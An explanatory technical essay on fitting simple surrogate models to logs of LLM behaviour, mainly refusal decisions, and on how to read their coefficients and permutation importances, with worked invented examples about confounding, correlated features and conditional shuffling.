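# Surrogate models fitted to logs of LLM behaviour: coefficients, permutation importance and their limits

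## What a surrogate explanation model is and how one is fitted to an LLM's logs

A surrogate explanation model is a simple statistical model that an analyst fits to the recorded behaviour of a more complicated one, the underlying model, to infer what the underlying model responds to. Here the underlying model is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text in reply to a prompt. The surrogate may be a regression equation with six terms or a decision tree with a few branches. It takes recorded properties of each prompt, such as length or topic, and predicts what the LLM did.

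The appeal of surrogates is mostly practical, since fitting one requires only a record of an LLM's inputs and outputs. It doesn't require the LLM's weights, the billions of numbers used in its computation, which many companies that sell access to LLMs keep private. The idea is older than LLMs. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, derived decision trees from small neural networks. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, apply surrogates to LLMs in medicine. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses "surrogate" differently, to mean an open LLM that stands in for a closed one rather than a simple model.

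### From a log to a fitted model

Suppose a company runs a help service on an LLM that it rents over the internet. Its log holds one row per request. Three invented rows:

| Request | Words in prompt | Topic | Earlier turns | Persona set by company | Reason given | Words in reply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have lost my key. How do I pick the lock on my back door? | 15 | locks | 0 | none | yes | 21 | refused |
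| How do I pick the lock on my back door? | 10 | locks | 0 | none | no | 18 | refused |
| What does a locksmith charge to open a back door? | 10 | prices | 2 | shop assistant | no | 164 | answered |

The company wants to know what makes the LLM refuse. Its analyst first picks the target, which is the column the surrogate has to predict. Here the target is the LLM's decision, coded as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. If the LLM had given a number instead, such as a risk score, the analyst could use it without recoding.

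The next step is to choose the features. Each has to be numeric, so "topic" becomes a set of yes/no columns, one per topic. The features must not include the words in the reply, for a reason explained below, even though adding them looks harmless.

The third choice is the class of model. For a yes/no target the usual one is logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

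where $p$ is the predicted probability of refusal, the $x$'s are the features and the $b$'s are the coefficients that the fitting procedure has to find. The left-hand side is the log-odds. Linear regression keeps the right-hand side and predicts a number directly. Both are additive in this form: each feature contributes its own amount, whatever the values of the others. A shallow decision tree sorts cases through a short series of yes/no questions, so it can represent an interaction, for instance a stated reason that matters for locks and nowhere else. A rule list is an ordered set of if-then statements in which the first one that applies gives the prediction.

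All of these models become unreadable if they grow too large. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user can follow a linear model to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is visible. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 internal nodes.

Before fitting, the analyst sets aside part of the data for testing. The first two rows of the table are near-copies. If one is in the training part and the other in the test part, a surrogate flexible enough to memorize the training answer gets the test answer right by repeating it. The analyst therefore keeps all variants of one prompt in the same part, and does the same with the turns of one conversation. An algorithm then fits the surrogate by searching for the coefficients or branches that give the smallest error on the training cases.

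What remains is to check the surrogate on the held-out cases. The measure is fidelity, which Craven and Shavlik define as the percentage of test cases on which the tree gives the same classification as the network. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, use the same quantity. For numerical outputs a common choice is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (g_i - f_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2},$$

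with $f_i$ the underlying model's output on case $i$, $g_i$ the surrogate's, and $\bar f$ the mean of the $f_i$. A value of 1 means a perfect copy; 0 means no better than always predicting the mean. One can also measure the average gap in log-odds. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), where an LLM plays the analyst and builds surrogates of clinical risk models through queries alone, the gap was 0.126 for the LLM's surrogates and 0.186 for those of the analyst in the comparison. Near a probability of one half, 0.126 is about three percentage points.

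Percentage agreement can be a misleading measure of how well a surrogate explains an LLM. If an LLM refuses 5% of requests, a surrogate that always predicts an answer agrees with it 95% of the time without explaining why it refuses any of them. Agreement is also limited by variation between runs. If an LLM refuses a given prompt in 70% of runs, no surrogate can match its single logged decisions on that prompt much more than 70% of the time, however good its features. Running each prompt many times and predicting the refusal rate avoids this limit but requires more queries.

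### The distribution of prompts is part of the explanation

The whole procedure aims at one objective. Write $f(x)$ for the LLM's output on prompt $x$, $\phi(x)$ for the logged features, $G$ for the class of simple models and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as prediction and output move apart. The surrogate is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\,\ell\big(g(\phi(x)),\, f(x)\big)\,\big].$$

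$P$ is the distribution of prompts, meaning which prompts occur and how often. Reports of coefficients often leave it out, even though a different $P$ can give a different $g^*$ for the same LLM.

Suppose an LLM rates the urgency of messages, and its rating equals the square of some feature $x$. If one analyst fits a straight line to messages with $x$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is 1. If a second analyst uses messages with $x$ spread evenly from 1 to 2, the slope is 3. (For values spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, the least-squares slope of $x^2$ is $a+b$.) Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state the general result for linear regression in *Models as Approximations, Part I*: when the true relation is held the same, the slopes depend on the distribution of the features if and only if that relation is nonlinear. Two studies with the same features and the same target can therefore report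 different slopes without contradicting each other. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to regression of any type, so it also applies to logistic surrogates.

Buja and colleagues add that a straight line fits better over a narrow range of feature values. A surrogate fitted to a log of very similar prompts can therefore have an excellent fidelity score but predict the LLM's behaviour poorly on unusual requests.

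Bastani and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they extracted a seven-node tree from a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree dealt mostly with states in which the cart moves left. They traced this to the simulation, where the cart starts off to the left, so the runs included few states in which it moves right.

Changing $P$ on purpose gives a local explanation, which covers a single case and its close variants rather than the whole set of cases that a global explanation covers. The best-known local method is LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues. For a text, LIME deletes random subsets of the words and runs the underlying model on each shortened version. It then fits a linear model that uses a limited number of words, giving more weight to versions close to the original. It minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $\pi_x$ is the closeness weighting around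 case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted error and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

Their example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have no bearing on either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Explaining a single prediction revealed a real problem, but it doesn't support a claim about all predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the other way round.

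In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) build a local surrogate for an LLM, using the LLM's own stated reasons as features. They ask the LLM for a probability and a weighted list of factors, change the weights slightly at random, ask for the probability again, and fit a linear model to the results. They say the fitted model shows which stated factors the LLM responds to, and they advise against using it to explain the underlying mechanism.

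### Decision, success and agreement with a human

Analysts fit surrogates to the LLM's decision (as in the lock-picking log), to whether the LLM succeeded at a task, or to whether its output matched a person's label. These targets are easy to confuse, but only a surrogate of the decision imitates the LLM. Success also depends on the task and on whoever wrote the tests. Agreement also depends on the person who gave the label, so a feature can predict disagreement simply because human labellers find cases with that feature hard.

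The results of Craven and Shavlik show how far fidelity and correctness can come apart. Their trees imitated networks on four problems:

| Problem | Network correct | Tree correct | Tree agrees with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a DNA task) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

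The heart disease tree closely matches the network's predictions, including many of its errors. The promoter tree agrees with the correct labels more often than with the network it is supposed to explain. The heart disease tree is therefore the better explanation of its network, although it is a less accurate classifier than the promoter tree.

*An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises* (Barbero Jiménez, 2024) is the clearest LLM case of the second target. Barbero Jiménez had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of that year, attempt about 14,300 exercises in eight programming languages from the website Codewars, and he wanted to know what drove its success. Removing parts of the input and rerunning the LLM would have cost too much, and he doubted that an explanation in terms of tokens, the word fragments an LLM processes, would be useful. So he fitted a surrogate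 to high-level features of the exercise: its difficulty rank, its age, how many people had completed it, what share of those who tried it had succeeded, and the popularity of the programming language.

He compared a linear classifier with XGBoost, a large ensemble of decision trees that can represent interactions. In five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, the linear model was right 74.88% of the time and the ensemble 74.91%, so he sensibly kept the linear model. The near-tie suggests that assuming additive effects reduced accuracy very little here, and that the surrogate's errors come mostly from factors that weren't logged. The reported accuracy may be slightly too high, though, because many exercises exist in several languages with the same rank and age, and the paper doesn't mention keeping those versions in the same fold.

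Barbero Jiménez then used SHAP values to divide the credit for each prediction among the features, and added up the shares. Difficulty features accounted for 46.6% of the total, features that suggest solutions leaked into the training data for 37.4%, and language for 16%. I would not put much weight on the 37.4% figure, though it is the most striking of the three.

The percentages are shares of the change in the surrogate's predictions, and the surrogate is wrong about one attempt in four, which Barbero Jiménez acknowledges adds noise. He also grouped the features by hand and concedes that none belongs purely to its group. He counts the number of people who completed an exercise as a leakage feature, but easy exercises also get more completions. An exercise's age is ambiguous in the same way. Human users also did better on older exercises, though the effect was weaker than for the LLM. This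 fits either the spread of solutions or a drift in how the site assigns ranks, and he found no evidence favouring either explanation.

### Who fills in the columns

A program can count the length of a prompt or the number of earlier turns with practically no error. Features such as topic, tone or whether the prompt gives a reason need judgement, and because logs are large, the judge is usually a trained classifier or another LLM. The target, such as whether the LLM refused, often needs judgement too. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a response counts as a refusal when the share of annotators who call it one reaches a threshold, and a classifier is then trained on those labels. If three out of five annotators see a refusal, the response counts as one at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8, so the choice of threshold affects the labels the surrogate is fitted to.

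The damage from labelling errors depends on whether they are random or correlated with a feature. If an LLM refuses 40% of medical requests and 10% of the rest, the difference is 30 points. A labeller that flips one label in ten at random changes these rates to 42% and 18%, which shrinks the difference to 24 points. Errors that correlate with a feature are worse, because they can create an effect that doesn't exist. If the LLM refuses 10% of requests on every topic, but its medical answers open with a disclaimer that the labeller mistakes for a refusal one time in five, the log will show 28% refusals for medicine and 10% elsewhere. The surrogate will then show an effect of topic that comes from the labeller's errors. Testing fidelity on held-out cases won't reveal the problem, because their labels contain the same errors, but comparing the labels with a hand-labelled sample will.

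We can now drop the reply-length column from the first table. Refusals are short, so one split at, say, 50 words would separate refused from answered requests almost perfectly. But the LLM cannot have based its decision on the length of a reply it had not yet written. Length follows from the decision, so a surrogate that uses it is given information about the outcome it is meant to predict.

*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) studied refusals by ChatGPT. Logistic regression on the words of the response identified refusals with 90.6% accuracy, and "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model" were strong indicators. Using only the words of the prompt, it reached 73.9%. The two figures come from different test sets, so they are only roughly comparable. The response model labels refusals well but does not explain why ChatGPT refuses.

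Leakage can also occur in the underlying model, and the surrogate should then show it. Bastani and colleagues trained a model to predict whether breast cancer would recur within 24 months and deliberately included an invalid feature, the time until recurrence. That feature appeared in all ten surrogate trees they extracted, and at the top of six, so the surrogates revealed a real fault in the model. Including reply length from an LLM's log is instead the analyst's mistake, and the remedy is to check whether each column's value existed before the LLM decided.

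### Logs of use and logs of experiments

In a log of ordinary use, people choose the prompts, so the features of those prompts may be correlated. For example, people who ask about locks may also write longer prompts and give more reasons, which makes it hard to separate the effects of topic, length and reasons given. A variable missing from the log may also confound the fit by affecting both a feature and the LLM's decision.

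In a designed experiment the analyst chooses the prompts, covering every topic with and without a reason, at several lengths, in equal numbers. The features then vary independently, so a coefficient comes closer to the effect of changing that feature alone. Craven and Shavlik worked partly in this way. Their algorithm, TREPAN, sent the network artificial cases with a randomly drawn value for each feature, as many as it needed to choose each branch. Some combinations produced this way would never occur in practice. Bastani and colleagues drew their cases from a distribution fitted to the real data, to stay closer to it, and their trees matched the underlying model better than trees grown from the original data alone on all five problems they tried.

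Such designs are harder to apply to text than to tables of patient data, because changing one feature of a prompt can change others. Adding a reason to the lock-picking request also made it five words longer, and changing the topic means rewriting the whole sentence. An analyst who has only a log of ordinary use can still sample the logged prompts, change one feature in each with as little rewriting as possible, and run the LLM on the edited prompts.

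## How to read coefficients and permutation importance: a worked example

Correlated features can mislead anyone who reads a fitted surrogate. This is easiest to see in an invented log, where we know the right answer in advance. Ours records two yes/no features for each of 400 requests to an LLM: D is 1 if the request names a drug, and L is 1 if the prompt is long. The LLM refuses 70% of the requests that name a drug and 10% of those that don't, regardless of length.

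| Request | D | L | Number | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, short | 0 | 0 | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| No drug, long | 0 | 1 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Drug, short | 1 | 0 | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Drug, long | 1 | 1 | 160 | 112 | 70% |

Requests about drugs in this log tend to be long. D and L have the same value in 320 of the 400 requests, a correlation of 0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses the same 400 rows for fitting and testing.

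### Coefficients and odds ratios

The logistic surrogate for this log is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_D D + b_L L.$$

For a short request without a drug, $p$ is 0.10, so the odds of refusal are 0.10/0.90, or 1/9. The intercept $b_0$ is the logarithm of these odds, −2.197. Naming a drug raises $p$ to 0.70 and the odds to 7/3, whose logarithm is 0.847. The coefficient $b_D$ is the difference between the two logarithms, 3.045. The coefficient $b_L$ is 0, because the refusal rate stays the same when only L changes.

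The exponential of a coefficient is its odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds when the feature goes up by one and the others stay fixed. For D it is $e^{3.045} = 21$. For L it is $e^0 = 1$, so the odds don't change.

An odds ratio of 21 doesn't mean that refusals are 21 times as frequent. They are seven times as frequent here (70% against 10%), and the rise is 60 percentage points. The same coefficient gives very different rises from other starting points:

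| Refusal rate without a drug | Rate with a drug, at an odds ratio of 21 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.5% | 16.5 |
| 10% | 70% | 60 |
| 50% | 95.5% | 45.5 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 9.5 |

The rise in points is the useful number for a company that wants to know how many customers a drug name affects. The analyst can get it from any surrogate by predicting every row with D set to 1 and again with D set to 0, then averaging the differences.

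Coefficients also depend on units. If the log held length in words instead of a yes/no column, the coefficient would give the change in log-odds per word, which would look tiny beside D's even if length mattered a lot. The usual remedy is standardisation, which multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature, so that each gives the change in log-odds for a typical difference between requests. D is 1 in half of the rows, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and its standardised coefficient is 1.52.

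However, a standardised coefficient depends on how common a feature's values are in users' requests, as well as on how the LLM responds to the feature. If only 5% of requests named a drug, the standard deviation would be 0.22 and the standardised coefficient 0.66, even with the same LLM and the same refusal rates. Raw coefficients are therefore better for comparing two logs.

### A feature that never reached the log

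Now suppose nobody recorded whether a request named a drug, so the analyst has only L. The LLM refused 16 + 28 = 44 of the 200 short prompts (22%) and 4 + 112 = 116 of the 200 long ones (58%). The odds of refusal are 0.282 for short prompts and 1.381 for long ones, which gives an odds ratio of 4.9 and a coefficient of 1.588 for L. An analyst would probably conclude, wrongly, that long prompts provoke refusals.

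Linear regression makes it easy to see where the number comes from. If the analyst predicts refusal (1 or 0) directly, the slopes with both features present are 0.60 for D and 0 for L. Leaving D out changes the slope of L to

$$b_L + b_D\,\delta = 0 + 0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.36,$$

where $\delta$ is the slope of D on L: 80% of long prompts name a drug and 20% of short ones do. The result is exactly the gap between 58% and 22%. L has picked up the effect of D in proportion to how well it predicts D. In this log D is a confounder for anyone who studies length, and the error would vanish if either $b_D$ or $\delta$ were zero.

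For logistic regression that last statement is not quite true. Suppose D and some other feature H are unrelated, each present in half of the requests. In requests without H, the refusal rates are 10% without D and 70% with it, as before. In requests with H, they are 50% and 95.5%, which again gives an odds ratio of 21 for D. If the log doesn't record H, only the average rates are visible, 30% and 82.7%, and the odds ratio for D falls to 11, even though H is not a confounder. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Two surrogates with different lists of features can therefore give different odds ratios for the same feature even if leaving out the others causes no confounding. The average rise in percentage points doesn't have this problem. It is 60 without H, 45.5 with H, and 52.7 in the pooled data, which is the mean of the two.

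### Confidence intervals and repeated prompts

A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above. With both features in the surrogate, the usual formula gives D a standard error of 0.34, so the interval for its odds ratio runs from about 11 to 41. The interval for L's odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 1.88. The estimate for L is exactly zero on the log-odds scale, but with 400 rows we can't rule out that a long prompt nearly doubles the odds, partly because D and L differ in only 80 requests.

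The surrogate without D gives L a confidence interval of 3.2 to 7.6, which looks precise but excludes the true value, 1, by a wide margin. Confidence intervals account for chance variation in which requests and decisions ended up in the log, but not for the error caused by a missing feature.

They also assume that the rows are independent, and logs of LLM experiments often violate this. Suppose the 400 rows came from 40 prompts with ten runs each. If the LLM made nearly the same decision on every run of a prompt, the log would hold about 40 independent observations rather than 400. The variance of a prompt feature's coefficient grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With $m = 10$ and $\rho$ close to 1, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, and the interval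 for D's odds ratio widens from 11–41 to about 2.5–175.

To estimate the uncertainty in the coefficients, the analyst resamples whole prompts, drawing 40 at random with replacement, taking all ten runs of each and refitting the surrogate. After about a thousand repeats, the spread of each coefficient across the refits gives its interval. Many statistics packages also offer "cluster-robust" standard errors, which use a formula to account for the grouping of runs by prompt. If the 40 prompts are rewordings of eight basic requests, the units to resample are the eight requests.

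### Permutation importance

A decision tree has no coefficients, and neither does a large ensemble of them. Permutation importance works for these as well, because it needs only predictions. Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), introduced the idea for ensembles that average many randomised trees. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page of documentation for a widely used Python library, sets out the procedure for any fitted model. First compute the model's score $s$ on a table of data, for instance its accuracy. Then shuffle the values in column $j$ at random across the rows, leave everything else in place, and compute the score again without refitting. Do this $K$ times. The importance is the average loss,

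$$I_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}.$$

In the invented log, the surrogate predicts a refusal if the request names a drug and an answer otherwise. It is right for 90% of the requests without a drug and 70% of those with one, so $s = 0.80$. After we shuffle D, the surrogate predicts a refusal for a random half of the rows. The LLM refused 40% of all requests, so the predictions are now right with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. The importance of D is therefore 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. L has a coefficient of 0, so shuffling it changes no predictions and its importance is 0.

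Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer a ratio of errors,

$$MR = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}}{e_{\text{orig}}},$$

where $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's expected error and $e_{\text{switch}}$ its expected error when the feature's value comes from another, randomly chosen row. They average over all pairs of rows, which removes the luck of a single shuffle. For D the ratio is 0.50/0.20 = 2.5, and 1 means no reliance. The difference and the ratio carry the same information as long as one reports the original error.

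Permutation importance has no sign. If the LLM instead refused 70% of requests that didn't name a drug and 10% of those that did, the coefficient would be −3.045, but the importance would still be 0.30. From a ranking by importance, the company can learn that drug names matter to the surrogate's predictions, but not whether they make refusal more or less likely.

The choice of score can determine whether a feature appears important. Suppose a more permissive LLM refuses 1% of requests without a drug name and 30% of those with one. The surrogate never gives refusal a probability above one half, so it always predicts that the LLM will answer, and shuffling D leaves its accuracy unchanged. The importance of D is then zero, although refusals are 30 times as frequent with a drug name. If the score were squared error on the predicted probabilities, shuffling D would increase the error. scikit-learn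 warns that the choice of metric can be critical for imbalanced data like these. SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a commercial implementation, says that Breiman and Cutler stopped using misclassification as the loss in 2003, calling it too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability given to the true class minus the highest probability given to any other.

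Permutation importance also depends on the mix of requests. If only 5% of them named a drug, the surrogate's accuracy would be 0.89 and shuffling D would lower it to about 0.83. D's importance would therefore fall from 0.30 to 0.06, even though the LLM and all the coefficients stayed the same.

Software usually prints a "±" beside each importance. In an example on diabetes patients, scikit-learn shuffles each column 30 times and reports 0.176 ± 0.048 for body mass index, for a model whose score is only 0.356. The ± measures how much the importance varies between shuffles, for one trained model and one set of test rows. It doesn't include how much the importance would vary with a different sample of prompts, so an analyst with repeated prompts still needs to resample them. Scikit-learn's documentation also warns that a feature that matters little to a poor model may matter a great deal to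 a good one, which applies here because the model leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### One feature under two names

LLM logs often contain the same information twice. One column (D1) might come from a keyword list of drug names and another (D2) from a classifier that labels the topic as pharmacy. Suppose they agree on every row.

The fit no longer has a unique answer, because any two coefficients that add up to 3.045 give the same predictions for all 400 requests. Analysts commonly add a weak penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which splits the total equally and gives each copy a coefficient of 1.52. Each copy now seems to multiply the odds by 4.6 rather than 21.

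When the analyst shuffles D1 alone, the surrogate still predicts an answer where both columns are 0 and a refusal where both are 1. Where they differ, the log-odds are −2.197 + 1.52 = −0.67, a 34% probability of refusal, so it predicts an answer. Requests without a drug therefore keep their 90% accuracy. Of the requests with a drug, half are still predicted to be refused (70% right) and half are now predicted to be answered (30% right), for an average of 50%. Overall accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70, so D1 has an importance of 0.10. By symmetry, so does D2. If the analyst shuffles the two columns together, moving each pair of values as a unit, accuracy falls to 0.50 and the importance is 0.30.

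The two separate values add up to 0.20, so adding them doesn't give the joint importance. An analyst who discards every feature with an importance below 0.15 would discard both copies and lose the only thing the LLM responds to. The documentation of ELI5, another Python library, warns about this use of a threshold.

The penalty caused the equal split. If D1 had received nearly all of the coefficient, its importance would be 0.30 and D2's would be zero, and the surrogate would make the same predictions on every logged request. Fisher and colleagues address this kind of ambiguity with model class reliance, the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models in a chosen class that predict almost as well as a reference model. Measured in accuracy, D1's range is 0 to 0.30. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting any single value in it, but the range is hard to compute for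 complicated models, and Fisher and colleagues call the case of neural networks an open problem.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) set out four axioms for explanation methods in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. One, redundancy-collapse consistency, applies when one feature is a noisy copy of another, $x_j = \alpha x_i + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z$, with $Z$ independent noise. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the explanation for the pair, with the copy's entry deleted, should approach the explanation after merging the pair into one feature. They prove that permutation importance satisfies the other three axioms when the loss is bounded and the model is smooth, and argue that it violates this one.

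The argument uses a single counterexample, the model $f = x_i + x_j$, which is enough to refute a general claim. Shuffling $x_i$ pairs it with values of $x_j$ that would never occur with it, and the resulting loss need not vanish as $x_j$ becomes an exact copy of $x_i$. The invented log provides a second counterexample, in which D1 scores 0.10 alongside its copy and 0.30 once the two are merged.

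The Mutual Conditional Information Ratio, the alternative Sengupta and colleagues favour, also fails the axiom as written. It scores a feature by the information it adds about the output once all the other features are known, as a share of the total. Neither of two exact copies adds anything once the other is known, so both score zero, which they count as passing the axiom. But if the copies were merged, the single column D would get a positive score, and the axiom requires the scores before and after merging to match.

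### Combinations that never occur

Shuffling D1 gives half of the rows D1 = 1 and D2 = 0 or the reverse, combinations that no request in the log has. The surrogate's prediction of 34% for these rows therefore comes from the penalty rather than from data, and the importance of 0.10 depends on that prediction.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), Hooker and Mentch regard this as the basic flaw of the method. (An expanded version with Zhou appeared in 2021 under a different title.) In their example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Shuffling a column in an LLM log can create similarly impossible rows, such as a request that repeats an earlier question in a conversation with no earlier turns.

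They tested the effect on simulated data with known weights, where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had weight 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the features were independent, a linear model, a random forest and a neural network all ranked the ten correctly. Then they gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The forest and the network ranked those two above the other three features with weight 1, and often above the feature with weight 1.2. The linear model still ranked the features correctly.

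For linear least squares they give a formula for why. The expected rise in squared error per case is

$$2\,b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j),$$

which depends on the coefficient and the feature's own spread, and on no other feature. (A linear surrogate of the invented log gives D 2 × 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.18.) A straight line continues in the same direction beyond the data, so it handles odd combinations gracefully. A forest does not. In a second simulation only $x_1$ affected the outcome, but $x_2$ was closely correlated with it. Where the data were dense, the forest's predictions followed $x_1$. In the empty corners of the plot each tree borrowed an average from one populated region or another, so predictions there varied with $x_2$ too, and shuffling sent many of the test points to those corners.

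Correlation between features can lower or raise their permutation importance. Scikit-learn's documentation describes the lowering, which follows from the formula. When a model splits a coefficient evenly between two near-copies, each gets half the coefficient and, because the formula squares it, a quarter of the importance. Extrapolation by a flexible model raises importance instead. The net effect depends on the model and the data, so an analyst can't correct for correlation by adding a little to each score.

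Permutation importance can also mislead when a regression surrogate contains interactions. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise products of features to the Boston Housing data, 506 records of house values. It predicted test cases well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92. When they shuffled features freely, a zoning variable had the highest importance, about 220, followed by the property tax rate. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations, the importance of zoning fell to 0.72, and access to highways and the tax rate ranked highest. The results for random forests fitted to the same data changed much less.

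### Conditional and grouped shuffling

There are two main ways to avoid absurd rows without giving up on shuffling, and they answer different questions.

Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) credits the idea to Strobl and colleagues in 2008. In the invented log, the analyst shuffles D separately among the short and the long prompts. Of the short prompts, 20% name a drug, so after the shuffle the surrogate predicts a refusal for a random 20% of them and is right in 66.8% of cases. For the long prompts, it is right in 54.8% of cases. The average accuracy is 0.608, so the conditional importance of D is 0.19 rather than 0.30. The rest of the 0.30 comes from information about D that one could have guessed from L.

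With a numerical feature, there may be no two cases alike, and so no matching groups to shuffle within. Borgonovo and colleagues instead convert each feature to a normal scale by rank, then predict the feature being tested from the others. They shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and undo the conversion. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the old ones if the features are jointly normal after the conversion (a Gaussian copula). Yes/no columns don't fit that assumption well, but shuffling within groups is simple when there are only a few of them.

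Conditional importance measures what a feature contributes that the others can't supply. This is a legitimate thing to measure, but readers often misinterpret it. In the ten-feature simulation, using the true formula in place of a fitted model, Borgonovo and colleagues report a value of 0.167 for the first feature when it is independent and 0.033 when it has a correlation of 0.9 with the second. Its weight is 1 in both cases. A feature with half that weight scores 0.044, so it ranks above the first feature in the correlated case. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* calls this a substantial underestimate. D1 and D2 are an extreme case because they are copies of each other. Rows with the same D2 also have the same D1, so shuffling D1 among them changes nothing, and each copy scores zero.

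Removing a feature and refitting gives a similar result. Without D, the best surrogate uses L and is right 68% of the time, a drop in accuracy of 0.12. Hooker and Mentch show that for linear models and squared error, conditional importance is about twice the increase in error from dropping the feature and refitting. In the invented log, the two values are 0.115 and 0.058. Fisher and colleagues object that refitting compares two models, so it measures how much worse the fitting algorithm does without the feature rather than how much either model relies on it. They are right, but the first measure may be the one that matters for deciding which columns to keep logging.

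Grouped permutation shuffles related columns together to measure how much the surrogate relies on the information they share. For D1 and D2, this joint importance is 0.30.

| Procedure | What the answer refers to | D, logged once | D1, beside its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one column freely | this surrogate's reliance on the column | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle it among similar rows | what the column adds to the others | 0.19 | 0 |
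| Drop it and refit | accuracy lost by not logging it | 0.12 | 0 |
| Shuffle D1 and D2 as a unit | reliance on what the copies share | – | 0.30 |

*Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) reports permutation importances for a classifier of objects in the sky. Three measures of an object's apparent size had importances that added up to 0.0007 when shuffled separately, but the group had an importance of 0.0021 when shuffled together. In a model fitted without redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects, the same group had an importance of 0.1422. The original model relied heavily on redshift, which had an importance of 0.5312, yet the model fitted without it lost less than 0.03 in its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the classes.

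The analyst has to choose the groups, and a group that is too broad hides which member matters. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes addressing masking another way, by removing a feature's correlates while computing its importance. This works for exact copies, since D1 and D2 would each get 0.30, but it is risky for features that are merely correlated. If the analyst removes D, refits the model and then shuffles L, accuracy falls from 0.68 to 0.50. Length therefore gets an importance of 0.18, which comes entirely from its correlation with drug names.

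### Why 0.80 is the best possible accuracy here

The surrogate gives the exact probability of refusal for every request, so an accuracy of 0.80 doesn't mean it missed a fifth of the LLM's behaviour. The LLM's decisions vary between runs, which limits agreement with single decisions to 0.80. Rerunning the LLM would predict those decisions less accurately than the surrogate does. If the company ran all 400 requests a second time, the new decisions would match the old ones in 82% of requests without a drug and 58% of those with one, or 70% overall.

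The log alone can't establish this. A second LLM with no randomness could produce the same log, row for row, if it refused according to a feature that nobody recorded and this led it to refuse 10% of requests without a drug and 70% of those with one. The surrogate would again score 0.80, but a better set of features could raise its score to 1.00.

Running every prompt 20 times distinguishes the two LLMs. The first will refuse a typical prompt about 14 times if the prompt names a drug and about twice if it doesn't. The second will refuse each prompt either every time or never. If the surrogate then predicts each prompt's refusal rate, its $R^2$ for the first LLM rises from 0.375 with single decisions to 0.92 with 20 runs, and would approach 1 with more. For the second LLM, $R^2$ stays at 0.375 however many times each prompt is run, which is a clear sign that a feature is missing.

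### Whose reliance is it?

For the analyst who never logged D, shuffling L lowers the surrogate's accuracy by 0.18. This correctly measures how much the surrogate relies on length, its only input, but it doesn't show that the LLM relies on length. The procedure never runs the LLM. It shuffles the L column, gets new predictions from the surrogate and compares them with the decisions the LLM made on the original prompts.

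To learn what makes the LLM refuse, the analyst has to change the prompts and run them again. The LLM refused 22% of the 200 short prompts. The surrogate without D predicts that this rate will rise to 58% if the analyst pads those prompts with harmless text until they count as long. When the analyst runs the padded prompts, the rate stays at 22%, apart from chance variation. Removing the drug name from the 200 requests that contain one lowers their refusal rate from 70% to 10%. These two tests show that naming a drug affects refusal and padding does not, which the coefficients and importances alone could not establish. The padding test would have exposed the error about length even if nobody had thought of drug names.

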